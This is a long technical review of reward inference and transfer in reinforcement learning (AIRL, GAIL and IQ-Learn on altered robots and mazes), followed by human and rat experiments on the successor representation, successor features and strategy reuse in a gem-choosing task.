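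Results in the maze were similar. Fu and colleagues found that only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With state-action rewards, the agent took its old path, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's copied policy also failed, scoring −29.9 (closer to zero is better). In Qureshi and colleagues' version, the state-only reward scored −8.1 and the state-action reward −19.3, compared with −5.0 for the true reward.

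In these early tests, state-only rewards therefore transferred better than the copied policy and ordinary state-action rewards, although Qureshi and colleagues' state-action reward with empowerment (explained below) did better still. On the ant, the state-only rewards earned only about half of what was possible. These results have also been replicated less than the number of papers suggests. Ni and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both report 130.3 for AIRL, the same figure as Fu and colleagues, even though both found that AIRL performed poorly on ordinary imitation tasks after a lot of tuning, so they probably copied the number. Qureshi and colleagues provide better evidence because they reran the test, and they got the same share of the true-reward score.

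The reward that transferred better was sometimes worse at reproducing the original behaviour. On the simulated half-cheetah, a running robot, with its body unchanged, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward in Fu and colleagues' tests, and 121 and 1,826 in Qureshi and colleagues' tests. Anyone who picked the reward that better reproduced the expert in training would have picked the state-action reward, which failed to transfer. But in Zeng and colleagues' tests on the same robot, the state-only reward did slightly better than the state-action reward.

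### What the copied policy was missing

The policy copied by GAIL was used in the altered body without further training, while the reward methods trained a new policy there with as much practice as the training algorithm needed. A fixed policy was unlikely to walk on two legs, so its failure is weak evidence about policies that adapt. A policy trained on ants with many different injuries would be a stronger comparison, because it could adjust its gait after a few steps.

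A second comparison in Zeng and colleagues measures the effect of training in the new body while inferring the reward. In reward transfer, the setting reported in the table above, the algorithm infers a reward from the healthy ant and then applies it to the disabled one. In data transfer, the algorithm receives the healthy ant's demonstrations but trains in the disabled body as it infers the reward. The maximum-likelihood method scored 222 with data transfer and 188 with reward transfer, while f-IRL scored 189 and 156.

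So the finished reward was less useful than the original demonstrations to a learner that could practise in the new body. That learner still inferred a reward, but the reward depended only on states, so the learner was in effect learning to go where the expert had gone, using whatever movements the new body allowed. A policy method could do this without a reward by matching the states the expert visited, but Zeng and colleagues' transfer comparison doesn't include such a method.

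All these scores measure performance. They don't show whether the transferred reward predicts the gait that an expert with two disabled legs would use.

### Why IQ-Learn failed

IQ-Learn learns the action values Q directly and derives both the policy and the reward from them. It saves computation by not solving for a new policy each time it changes the reward. It recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q(s, a).

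Zeng and colleagues attribute its poor transfer to this step. Q includes the value of everything that follows an action under the training dynamics. The subtraction leaves only the immediate reward if Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that an action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. A neural network satisfies this equation only approximately, so the recovered reward still depends partly on the training dynamics.

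Even a perfect Q would not solve the problem. At the doors, Q is 2.94 higher for going left. If the value of the food room is also 2.94 higher than that of the empty room, the subtraction leaves no reward for going left. If both rooms have a value of 0, it leaves a reward of 2.94 for going left. The original trials are consistent with either result.

IQ-Learn may also have scored −1.0 simply because it never learned the healthy ant's behaviour. If so, the result is weak evidence about transfer. Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn's training unstable. They could not match its published performance on the ordinary ant, so they printed the score from the original IQ-Learn paper instead. The same applies to GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that Fu and colleagues tested. It scored about −44 on the disabled ant, but it had earned less than a third of the expert's score on an ordinary ant.

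### Tasks that need rewards for actions

Qureshi and colleagues object that many tasks need a reward that depends on actions. Rewards for walking robots usually penalize large forces at the joints, which a state-only reward can't do. In their experiments, the disabled ant trained on a state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, and they attribute its low score to this.

If they are right, Fu and colleagues' proof does not apply to the ant, because the proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. The same problem would arise with an animal that avoids effort. Using a state-only reward, researchers would have to explain its reluctance to climb a hill as a dislike of hilltops, and they would wrongly predict that it also avoids a hilltop it could reach without climbing.

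Their alternative keeps a reward r(s, a) but replaces the freely learned function h with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its next state. The policy also learns to seek states with high empowerment, which is meant to keep it from overfitting the demonstrations. Training on this reward gave 81 per cent of the true-reward score on the ant and −7.0 in the maze.

A reward that depends on actions can therefore still transfer, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. The reward term can absorb any part of the advantage that empowerment doesn't explain, so the evidence for this method is its results in two test environments.

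### Fixing the reward by convention

More recent work deals with the ambiguity in other ways. Villin and colleagues observe the expert under several dynamics. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations from one environment and let the reward depend on state and action. They settle the undetermined part by convention, requiring the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy to equal a number the modeller supplies.

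In the doors example, the animal's only action in either room is to leave, so this anchoring convention fixes the rewards of both rooms. If the modeller sets both to 0, all 2.94 becomes a reward for going left, but if the modeller sets the food room 2.94 above the empty one, going left earns nothing extra. Hao and colleagues say they do not try to resolve all reward ambiguities, and they study the errors that remain once someone has picked a reward.

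They tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, using no treatment as the anchor. The usual procedure infers the reward first and then plans with it under the new dynamics, so errors in the inferred reward carry over into the plan. Their coupled method estimates the reward and the values in the new environment together, which removes one source of this error.

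With 2,500 expert episodes and the least random of the three target policies, the mean squared error of the estimated state values fell from 83.4 to 6.7. The value lost by the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so much better value estimates barely improved the policy's performance. Hao and colleagues did not include a copied policy, so their experiment can't show whether the reward was needed.

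### When the expert really has a reward

In the ant and maze tests, the experimenters had trained the experts on a fixed reward, but the reward function that state-action AIRL inferred still worked badly after the change. A failed transfer is therefore evidence against the particular reward that the method inferred, but not good evidence that the subject has no fixed reward.

Rewards inferred without extra restrictions also failed to transfer. A reward that depends on both state and action can encode the whole copied policy, and nothing in training on one environment favours a different reward. Rewards transferred when the modeller added a restriction, such as state-only rewards or empowerment. If a scientist infers a reward from a healthy animal and it correctly predicts how the animal moves after an injury, the success supports the restriction and the reward together. The scientist would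 need to compare the reward with a policy that had also learned from animals with other injuries, because a policy copied only from the healthy animal was bound to fail.

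## Changed rewards versus changed routes: tests of the successor representation in people

The experimenters in the last section knew what their experts wanted because they had trained them on a fixed reward. Psychologists can get some of the same certainty about people by paying them. If a participant wants money throughout, the experimenter can change how much an outcome pays, or which outcome a route leads to, and check whether the participant's preferences change accordingly. Someone who plans with a fixed desire for money should adjust equally well to both changes. Someone who relies on the successor representation, the table of expected later visits from the example of the two doors, should adjust to a changed payoff but not to a changed route.

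### From expected visits to values

Suppose an agent keeps to one policy, and let T(s, s′) be the probability that state s′ follows state s under that policy. (Earlier, T stood for the dynamics alone. Here it includes the agent's own choices.) Let r be the list of rewards of all the states. The agent collects r at once, expects γTr from the next step and γ²T²r from the step after that, where γ is the discount factor. The list of state values is therefore

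V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves r as it is. The matrix M is the successor representation. Its entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s, and the start itself counts as a visit. The value of a state is then V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), summed over all the states s′.

An agent can learn M without knowing T. After each step from s to s′, it adjusts row s of the matrix:

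M(s, :) ← M(s, :) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, :) − M(s, :)].

Here α is the learning rate, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere. The rule moves the prediction for s towards one visit to s plus whatever the agent already predicts from s′. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) call an agent that learns this way SR-TD and credit the original idea to Dayan. The agent learns the rewards separately. The model's weakness arises because each step changes only the row for the state the agent has just left.

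### Swapping payoffs and swapping steps

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, designed an experiment around this weakness. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, numbered here 1-3-5 and 2-4-6. Suppose the first ends with a payment of 10 and the second with a payment of 1. We can set the discount factor to 1 because both sequences stop after three states.

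Once the agent has learned the sequences, row 1 of M contains one visit each to states 1, 3 and 5, and row 2 contains one visit each to states 2, 4 and 6. Only states 5 and 6 give any reward, so state 1 is worth 10 and state 2 is worth 1.

The experimenter then swaps the payments and shows the agent only the ends of the sequences, 3-5 (which now pays 1) and 4-6 (which now pays 10). The agent changes two entries in its list of rewards. Rows 1 and 2 still predict visits to states 5 and 6, so the value of state 1 drops to 1 and the value of state 2 rises to 10. Both values are immediately correct, although the agent hasn't been back to either state. A model-free agent would still value state 1 at 10, because nothing has happened there to change its stored value.

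In the other version, the payments stay the same and the experimenter swaps the last steps. The agent sees that state 3 now leads to state 6, which pays 1, and state 4 leads to state 5, which pays 10. Rows 3 and 4 change, so the agent correctly values state 3 at 1. But row 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, so state 1 keeps its old value of 10. This contradicts the new value of state 3, since state 1 leads only there. A planner would combine the step from 1 to 3 with the new step from 3 to 6 and correctly value state 1 at 1.

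Only a changed route, not a changed payoff, can therefore distinguish this model from a planner here. The experimenter has to keep the participant from experiencing the whole new route, though, because a few trips would correct the model's predictions, as they did at the two doors. With a learning rate of one half, two trips along each new route are enough to make the agent prefer state 2, as the planner does.

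### What people did

Participants watched the full sequences and said which starting state they preferred. They then watched the altered endings, always beginning from the second stimulus, and gave their preference again. The revaluation score measures how far the preference moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, give the average scores of the 58 participants as 0.52 when the payoffs changed and 0.45 when the route changed, each with a standard error of 0.02. (They print a *t* value of 10.1 for this difference. In the original paper that number belongs to a comparison with a control condition, and the value for payoff against route is 2.89, which is much less overwhelming.)

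Model-free choice predicts a score of 0 in both conditions, and perfect planning predicts 1 in both. A mixture of the two can produce any score in between, but the score should be the same in both conditions. The successor representation on its own predicts 1 when the payoffs change and 0 when the route changes. Since people adjusted to both changes, and slightly better to the change in payoffs, Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine planning with a successor representation.

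A rough calculation suggests that the successor representation's share of the mixture is small. Suppose it supplies a fraction *w* of a participant's valuation and planning supplies the rest, while noise, forgetting and any model-free habit shrink both scores by the same factor *k*. The payoff score is then *k* and the route score is *k*(1 − *w*), which gives a *k* of 0.52 and a *w* of about 0.13. A prediction that assumes people want money and replan would therefore miss more because of the shrinkage common to both conditions, where people adjusted only about half as much as they should have, than because of the successor representation.

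As with the simulated ant, neither error is good evidence that the subject has no fixed reward. The successor representation also contains a list of rewards, but it differs from the planner in how it uses them to make a choice. A failure to adjust to a new route is therefore evidence only against replanning.

### Old memories as a rival explanation

The gap between the two scores could also have a simpler cause. A planner that sometimes forgot the new order of the stimuli, but remembered the new payments, would do worse on changed routes even if it stored no long-run predictions.

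Giallanza and colleagues built a model of roughly this kind. It stores a separate memory of every stimulus it has seen, along with the reward and a context, which is a fading record of the preceding stimuli. To value a starting state, the model retrieves a memory that matches the state and context, updates the context, retrieves the next memory, and adds up the rewards along the way. This resembles planning, but the model has no table of transitions to correct, and its old memories compete with the new ones.

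That competition is worse after a change of route. Suppose the model has started from state 1 and reached state 3. The outdated memory of state 5 is stored with a context that includes both 1 and 3, because the three states originally appeared in a row. The newer memory of state 6 is stored with a context that includes only 3, because the altered sequence began there. The outdated memory therefore matches the current context better, and the model sometimes retrieves it. When only the payoffs change, the old contexts are still linked to the right stimulus.

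In 58 simulated runs, the model scored 0.52 for changed payoffs and 0.34 for changed routes, while people scored 0.52 and 0.45. Like people, the model scored lower for changed routes, but its gap was more than twice as large. Still, the result shows that the pattern doesn't require a stored matrix of expected visits.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by letting participants fully learn the new route and then switching back to the old one. An agent with a single matrix would have overwritten its old predictions and would have to relearn them, whereas the memory model would still have the old episodes and could recover quickly. Giallanza and colleagues point to a similar effect in conditioning experiments, where people and animals that have stopped responding to an association adapt quickly when it returns.

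### Repairing the successor representation

Russek and colleagues tested the original successor representation on a simulated detour. The agent learns the shortest path to a reward, and then the experimenter blocks the path. When placed next to the barrier, the agent learns that it can't get through, but it updates only the row of its successor matrix for that position. When returned to the start, it still heads for the barrier. It failed under all of the wide range of settings they tested. They cite early evidence that animals can handle such detours, and conclude that the original version can't fully explain flexible behaviour.

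They then tried two fixes. The first, SR-MB, stores the one-step transitions and recomputes M from them before each choice, using M = (I − γT)⁻¹, which equals the infinite sum above. This lets it take the detour immediately. But T depends on the agent's old choices as well as the layout, so SR-MB still predicts what will happen if the agent keeps choosing as before.

This leads to errors when a new payoff should change a later choice on the route. Suppose an agent can go to junction A, which offers a choice between 5 and 1, or to junction B, which leads to a payment of 7. The agent has learned to take the 5 at A, so A is worth 5 and it goes to B. The experimenter then raises the payment of 1 to 10 and shows the agent the new amount without letting it pass through A. A planner switches to A, but SR-MB still computes A's value from the old choice of 5 and goes to B. Russek and colleagues call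 this test policy revaluation, and both SR-MB and SR-TD failed it in their simulated maze. A changed payoff can therefore distinguish a successor representation from a planner, provided that it lies on a branch the old policy avoided.

The other repair, SR-Dyna, replays remembered steps in the time between choices. It stores expected visits for each pair of state and action, and during replay it assumes the agent will take the best action under the current rewards, whatever it did at the time. When it replays the step to junction A, it therefore credits that step with the reward of 10. With 10,000 replayed steps, SR-Dyna passed the policy test in the simulated maze. The table compares it with Dyna-Q, an older method that uses replay to update stored values directly.

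| Agent | Changed payoff | Changed route | Changed payoff on an avoided branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original successor representation (SR-TD) | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| Recomputed before each choice (SR-MB) | Adjusts | Adjusts | Fails |
| SR-Dyna with enough replay | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| SR-Dyna with too little replay | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna-Q with enough replay | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
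| Dyna-Q with too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Full planner | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |

With enough replay, SR-Dyna makes the same choices as a planner in all three tests, so a better-designed maze probably won't tell them apart. Russek and colleagues suggest changing the timing instead. If the break between the change and the test is short, or filled with a distracting task, SR-Dyna has less opportunity for replay. It should then fail on changed routes but still adjust to changed payoffs. A planner does its computation when it has to choose, so a short break shouldn't affect it, but a tight deadline should. SR-Dyna can choose quickly because it only has to look up its predictions.

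A distracting task might also make participants forget what they have just learned, which would hurt a planner too. The changed-payoff condition provides a check on this. If the scores fall equally for payoffs and routes, forgetting is the likelier explanation, and if only the route score falls, a lack of replay is. (Even then, the experimenter should ask participants which stimulus now follows state 3, in case new routes are simply easier to forget than new payments.)

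### Latent learning

The changed-payoff test is much older than the successor representation. Blodgett and Tolman let rats explore a maze with no food in it, and the rats showed little sign of learning. Once food appeared in the goal box, they did better than rats that had been fed there from the start without exploring the maze first. This effect, called latent learning, became central evidence for Tolman's theory that animals form a map of their surroundings.

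Adapting to a changed reward doesn't show that people plan with a map. Russek and colleagues let an SR-TD agent wander at random through a simulated maze, then repeatedly placed it at a new reward. On its first trial from the maze's starting point, the agent already had the values it needed to take the shortest path.

Later experiments found that the way rats explore also affects how fast they later learn. In a study by Karn and Munn, described in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026), some rats explored until they reached the place where food would later be, while others explored for as long but left the maze from wherever they happened to be. The first group learned faster once there was food, and both groups learned faster than rats that had not explored. In a study by Sutherland and Linggard,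 rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Those that had first experienced a platform in the wrong place started slower than rats new to the pool but soon overtook them.

A successor representation should be sensitive to this, because M depends on what the agent did while learning it. If an agent's trials keep ending where the food will later be, it learns to predict visits there from the rest of the maze. Menezes and colleagues simulated the experiments with a version of the model that uses neural networks and replay. They gave it 50 trials without reward, then 50 with reward. It learned faster after exploration that ended at the future reward location than after random exploration, exploration that ended in the wrong place, or no exploration.

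The match with the rats is qualitative. To represent the time that rats spent confined in the goal box, Menezes and colleagues replayed extra transitions from the goal to itself, except in the condition where agents explored continuously. These extra transitions may account for part of the advantage of ending at the goal, and so for part of the match.

A rat that plans might also learn faster after exploring near the goal, if the rats it is compared with never got to know that part of the maze. A sharper test would let every rat take every step in the maze often enough to know it well, and vary only how often each rat headed towards the place where food would later appear. The extra trips should then help a rat that uses a successor representation, but not one that plans with a complete map.

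### Rats and people in a maze with moving gaps

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, kept the goal fixed and changed the route many times. Their maze was a square of 100 floor sections, and removing sections left gaps that blocked the way. Nine rats ran through a real maze, and 18 people walked through a virtual one. All faced the same 25 layouts, with ten trials on each and 45 seconds per trial to reach a hidden goal.

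De Cothi and colleagues compared three models: a model-free agent, a successor representation, and a planner that learned the layout and searched through possible paths. Each model learned as it followed the path the rat or person had taken, and the researchers calculated the probability that the model assigned to each next move. The successor representation predicted the moves best, and was the most probable of the three models on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials.

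For people, the successor representation's log-likelihood was 538 higher than the planner's and 1,911 higher than the model-free agent's. For rats, the differences were 225 and 842. These differences are very strong evidence for the successor representation over the other two models, and the ranking held across individuals. But the human data covered 4,500 trials (18 people with 250 trials each), so the advantage over the planner was only about 0.12 per trial. On an average trial, the successor representation gave a person's path a probability about 13 per cent higher than the planner did.

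All three models had the same fixed goal, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of what someone with a correct inferred reward would predict after a change in the dynamics. The planner, which replanned with a learned map, did not predict people's moves best, but it reached the goal most often and its success rate was the closest to theirs.

De Cothi and colleagues also simulated new paths from each model and measured how close they came to people's real paths. In the first five trials on a layout, people's paths were closer to the planner's, and in the last five they were closer to the successor representation's. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people save effort by relying on stored predictions once they are doing well enough. But later trials also started from positions that required longer and more complicated routes, which may have contributed to the change. Randomizing the order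 of the starting positions would show whether experience with a layout or route length makes people stop planning.

This maze is a less clean test than Momennejad and colleagues' task of whether people can combine old and new knowledge. Rats and people walked the altered routes themselves over many trials, so a successor representation could correct its rows repeatedly. Even on the first trial, fog limited how far people could see, so a planner that hadn't yet found a gap would walk towards it, just as a successor representation would. The evidence comes from small differences over thousands of moves, so it depends more on the details of each model. De Cothi and colleagues mention replay as a way to improve their agents, and it would be worth adding because it could bring the successor representation's predictions closer to the planner's.

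## A gem-collecting game: do people plan afresh or reuse old solutions?

The successor representation in the last section stores predictions for one policy. An agent that has solved several tasks could store predictions for each solution, then handle a new task by picking the old solution with the highest predicted reward there. If people do this, predictions of their choices from inferred rewards can be wrong. Two people who want money equally will sometimes choose differently if one reuses old solutions and the other plans afresh.

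### Scoring stored policies on a new task

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

Here φ is a list of features, such as how many objects of each kind the agent picks up on that step, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Tasks share the same features and differ only in w.

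The successor features of a policy π are the discounted feature totals that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

Because w is the same at every step, the value of the action is Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w, so the agent can evaluate an old policy on a new task with one multiplication per feature.

Generalised policy improvement does this for all the stored policies π₁, …, πₙ and takes the action with the highest score under any of them:

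π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w.

The agent repeats the comparison in every state, so it can follow one stored policy as far as a junction and a different one afterwards. Barreto and colleagues prove that the result is at least as good on the new task as every stored policy, provided the stored values are exact, and it can be better than all of them. They also bound how far it falls short of the best possible policy. With exact values, the shortfall is at most

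2φ_max minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ / (1 − γ),

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature list (treated as a vector) and wⱼ are the weights of the tasks the agent has already solved. The guarantee gets weaker as the new task moves away from the nearest old one.

In one of their simulations, an agent moved through four rooms collecting three classes of objects, and the rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies.

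A universal value function approximator is a single network that takes the state, the action and a description of the task, and outputs a value Q(s, a, w). In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) say that it generalises by interpolation, using the values it learned for some task descriptions to estimate values for others. It doesn't re-evaluate an old policy on the new task, as successor features do. Accurate successor features give that policy's value under any new weights, whereas the network's estimate may be poor for a task unlike those it was trained on.

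(Barreto and colleagues point out that the maximum in the formula above is itself a function of state, action and task weights, so in a sense it is a universal value function approximator too. The psychological question is how people arrive at the values.)

### One new task, one trial

*Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, 2021) compared both ideas with ordinary planning and model-free learning. Participants made two choices in a row on each trial. As Carvalho and colleagues describe the task, the same choices always led to the same places, and each place had its own features, but the weights on the features changed from task to task. At the end, participants faced a single trial with new weights.

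People tended to choose whichever trained policy earned more on the new task, even when one they hadn't trained on would have earned more. A planner with a full map would have found the better policy, while a model-free learner could not have identified which of its old policies suited the new weights.

A single test trial gives participants no time to learn the new task, but it can't show whether a person reuses solutions consistently. The evidence comes from three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one. Tomov and colleagues limit their published claim to participants who could learn the task.

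### The gem game

Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, gave 38 people many more test trials, in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants saw the current prices of three kinds of gem and then chose one of four cities, which held all three kinds in different amounts. A city's profit was the total of each gem's price times its quantity, and a gem with a negative price brought a loss. Participants knew this rule because they had to work out the profit correctly for three examples before the scan.

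They had to learn the gem numbers from a feedback screen after each training trial. The numbers were:

- city 1: [120, 50, 110]
- city 2: [90, 80, 190]
- city 3: [140, 150, 40]
- city 4: [60, 200, 20]

Training used four sets of prices. At [1, −1, 0], cities 1 to 4 yield 70, 10, −10 and −140, so city 1 is best. City 1 is also best at [1, −2, 0], and city 4 is best at [−1, 1, 0] and [−2, 1, 0], so cities 2 and 3 are never the best choice in training.

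After 32 training trials, the experimenters mixed in 20 test trials with new prices and no feedback. With prices of [2, −1, −1], city 3 is worth 2 × 140 − 150 − 40 = 90 and city 1 is worth 2 × 120 − 50 − 110 = 80. A full planner compares all four cities and goes to city 3. A reuser, which scores only the solutions that were best in training, compares cities 1 and 4 and goes to city 1. The table gives the payoffs for all four test tasks.

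| Prices | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 | Full planner | Reuser | People's most common choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [2, −1, −1] | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 | City 3 | City 1 | City 1 |
| [−1, 1, 1] | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 | City 2 | City 4 | City 4 |
| [1, −1, 1] | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 | City 2 | City 1 | City 1 |
| [1, 1, −1] | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 | City 3 | City 4 | Cities 3 and 4, about equally |

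The two models predict different choices on every test task, but they calculate a city's value in the same way. Each trial has only one choice, so there are no later rewards to add up, and a city's successor features are just its gem numbers. Hall-McMaster and colleagues note that an agent applying generalised policy improvement to every city it had visited would make the same choices as the full planner. The experiment can therefore test which solutions people consider, but not whether they store long-run predictions.

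### What people chose

People chose city 1 or city 4 on 68.81 per cent of test trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from random choice and 0 per cent from full planning. On those trials, they chose the better of the two cities 92.86 per cent of the time. A model-free habit can't explain this, because it would lead people back to those cities regardless of the new prices. Overall, people made the choice predicted by reusing old solutions on about 64 per cent of test trials.

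The reuser loses little by ignoring half the cities. Averaged over the four test tasks, it earns 165 points per trial, compared with 180 for the full planner, 147 for people and 77 for random choice. Over the whole game, including training trials, perfect planning would have increased the reuser's profit by only about 4 per cent, so it would be hard to tell the reuser from the full planner by performance alone.

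An inferred reward can also predict the reuser's choices. Suppose that people want profit but also get 25 points of pleasure from going to city 1 or city 4. As in the artificial environments, the training data don't rule out such a reward, because it only increases the lead of the cities that were already the best choices. Planning with it gives the reuser's choice in all four test tasks.

The experiment had a safeguard against this explanation. Each participant played six blocks, and the experimenters changed the cities' gem numbers between blocks, so if Sydney was city 1 in one block, it had a different role in the next. A fixed liking for Sydney therefore can't explain the results. The extra 25 points would have to move to whichever cities had recently given good results, and a reward that follows past success is hard to distinguish from reuse.

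### Could a noisy planner do this?

The best city beats the reuser's choice by only 10 or 20 points, so a planner that made small errors would often pick the reuser's city. But noise that affects all cities alike can't account for the size of the effect. The reuser's city is the second best in all four tasks, so a planner with this kind of noise would choose it less often than the best city, and therefore on fewer than half of the trials.

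We can use the training trials to predict a planner's test choices more exactly. By the time the test tasks began, participants were choosing the best city on about 93 per cent of training trials. Under the noisy choice rule used earlier, a planner matches that rate when β, the amount of randomness, is about 32 points. With the same β at test, a planner would make the reuser's choice on 38 per cent of trials, compared with 64 per cent for participants.

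For the prices [1, 1, −1], however, a noisy planner fits the choices well. People went to city 3 on 41.83 per cent of these trials and to city 4 on 40.24 per cent, and a planner with a β of 145 would have split its choices 42 to 40. But that β implies far more noise than people showed in training. It also predicts the wrong choice in the other three tasks, where people made the reuser's choice about 72 per cent of the time.

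The even split is also an average over people who chose city 3 at very different rates. Each person saw these prices about 30 times. If everyone had chosen city 3 with the same probability, the standard deviation between people would have been about 9 percentage points, but it was 33.

### A planner with patchy knowledge

A more serious rival explanation is that people plan afresh but know cities 2 and 3 less well than the other two. They chose each of these cities on only about 6.5 per cent of training trials, or about three times per block. Random errors in what they learned wouldn't be enough to explain the results, because such errors would make the best city look too good as often as too bad. But people who are unsure about a city may sensibly guess that it's closer to average than it is.

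Suppose the planner remembers cities 1 and 4 exactly, but its figures for cities 2 and 3 are shifted 30 per cent of the way towards the average of all four cities. In the task [2, −1, −1], the payoff it expects from city 3 falls from 90 to 61.5, so it chooses city 1, which pays 80. The same error also changes its choice in the other three tasks. This planner considers every city on every trial but still makes the same choices as the reuser.

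Some evidence suggests that poor memory contributed. After the scan, participants estimated how many gems each city had held in the final block. Those with larger errors for cities 2 and 3 made the reuser's choice more often, with a rank correlation of 0.493. Test trials gave no feedback, so reusing solutions at test can't have caused the poor memory by depriving people of feedback. Less exploration during training could have caused both the poor memory and the reuse. On the other hand, average errors did not differ reliably between the trained and untrained cities, although participants were more confident about cities 1 and 4 than about city 3. Hall-McMaster and colleagues say their design can't distinguish reuse from planning with a partial or noisy model.

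Another gap in people's knowledge could also explain the odd result for [1, 1, −1]. The third gem had a price of 0 in every training task, so participants could do perfectly in training without learning how many of these gems each city held. Consider a planner that knew how many of the first two gems each city held and ignored the third. At prices of [2, −1, −1], it would value the four cities at 190, 100, 130 and −80, and choose city 1. It would choose city 4 at [−1, 1, 1] and city 1 at [1, −1, 1]. At [1, 1, −1], it would value city 3 at 290 and city 4 at 260, and choose city 3.

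So a planner that ignores one gem matches the reuser in three tasks and the full planner in the fourth, which is the task where people split. In that task it prefers city 3 by only 30 points, its smallest margin. It would still choose city 3 most of the time, so explaining the even split would require extra noise or some participants who reused solutions. Participants also had reason to attend to the third gem, because after the first block they knew that its price would matter at test. The published analysis averages each person's memory errors over the three gems. Analysing the errors separately for the gem that had been worthless in training would show whether people neglected it.

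### Similar prices, similar choices

A value approximator can behave just like the planner that ignores the third gem. A simple one stores three adjustable numbers for each city, multiplies them by the three prices and adds the results. With enough feedback about city 3, the first two numbers approach 140 and 150. The third price is always 0 in training, so the third number never affects a prediction and stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, the approximator ignores the third gem.

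More complex networks needn't behave exactly like this, but the same three test tasks are easy for them. The prices [2, −1, −1] resemble the training prices for which city 1 was best, because in both cases the first gem is worth having and the second is not. [1, −1, 1] also resembles these, and [−1, 1, 1] resembles the prices for which city 4 was best. [1, 1, −1] is unlike any of the training tasks. In the terms of the bound above, its distance from the nearest one is 2.24, compared with 1 to 1.41 for the others. (The bound itself is of little use here. It allows the reuser to lose about 1,000 points on this task, where it loses 10.)

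After seeing the results, Hall-McMaster and colleagues simulated a value approximator, which fitted much of the behaviour, including the split at [1, 1, −1]. They suggest that some participants may have relied on similarities between the old and new prices. They also say that the test task was less similar to the training tasks in Tomov and colleagues' experiment, where only a minority of participants looked like value approximators. An experiment that varied this similarity would help distinguish value approximators from reusers, because it should not affect a reuser with accurate gem numbers.

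### What the brain scans add

Hall-McMaster and colleagues looked in the brain scans for evidence against the value approximator. They trained a classifier to recognise from brain activity which city a participant was looking at on the feedback screen, then applied it to the test trials. In visual areas at the back and underside of the brain, it assigned the better of the two trained cities an average probability of 28.07 per cent, about 4 points more than it assigned the city with the highest payoff. Chance was 25 per cent. In a region at the front of the brain associated with rules for action, it assigned the same trained city 25.85 per cent.

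Some of this signal may come from the choice itself. When the researchers excluded trials on which the participant chose the city in question, the effect remained in the visual areas but disappeared at the front of the brain. Participants with a stronger signal in the visual areas reused solutions more often (rank correlation 0.447).

A standard value approximator evaluates every available action, so Hall-McMaster and colleagues expected it to activate all the cities equally. At [1, 1, −1], it should at least produce similar signals for cities 3 and 4, but the visual areas showed a signal for city 4 and none for city 3.

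This is weak evidence about how people chose. The classifier failed to detect city 3 even though participants went there on 42 per cent of those trials, so it could easily have missed cities that they considered and rejected. Those choices also count against the reuse account, since someone reusing old solutions would never choose city 3. Hall-McMaster and colleagues also mention that people pay more attention to images that have earned them rewards before. This could strengthen the signal for cities 1 and 4 however people chose.

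If people reuse old solutions by multiplying stored gem numbers by the new prices, the gem numbers for the trained cities should also be detectable. The researchers found no sign of them in any of the four regions they examined. The method may have lacked sensitivity, because the researchers had to train the number classifier on a different task. Or people may have worked out an answer the first time they saw each set of test prices and repeated it the other four times in the block.

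### A market where people planned

*Multi-task Learning in the Human Brain* (Ludwig, Siegel and Schulz, 2025) reports an experiment with 42 people whose results favoured planning. Participants collected fruit for animals whose different tastes they had already learned. On each trial they made two left-or-right choices and picked up a fruit after each one. The fruit stayed in place for nine trials before the experimenters rearranged it. The first six of these trials used up to three animals, and the last three used new ones.

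Ludwig and colleagues compared a planner that remembers where the fruit is, a model-free learner that stores separate values for each animal, and an equal mixture of the two. On the trials with new animals, the planner was the best model for 24 of the 42 participants, and nobody was purely model-free. People who had practised with more animals did better with new ones, and had also explored more paths by then.

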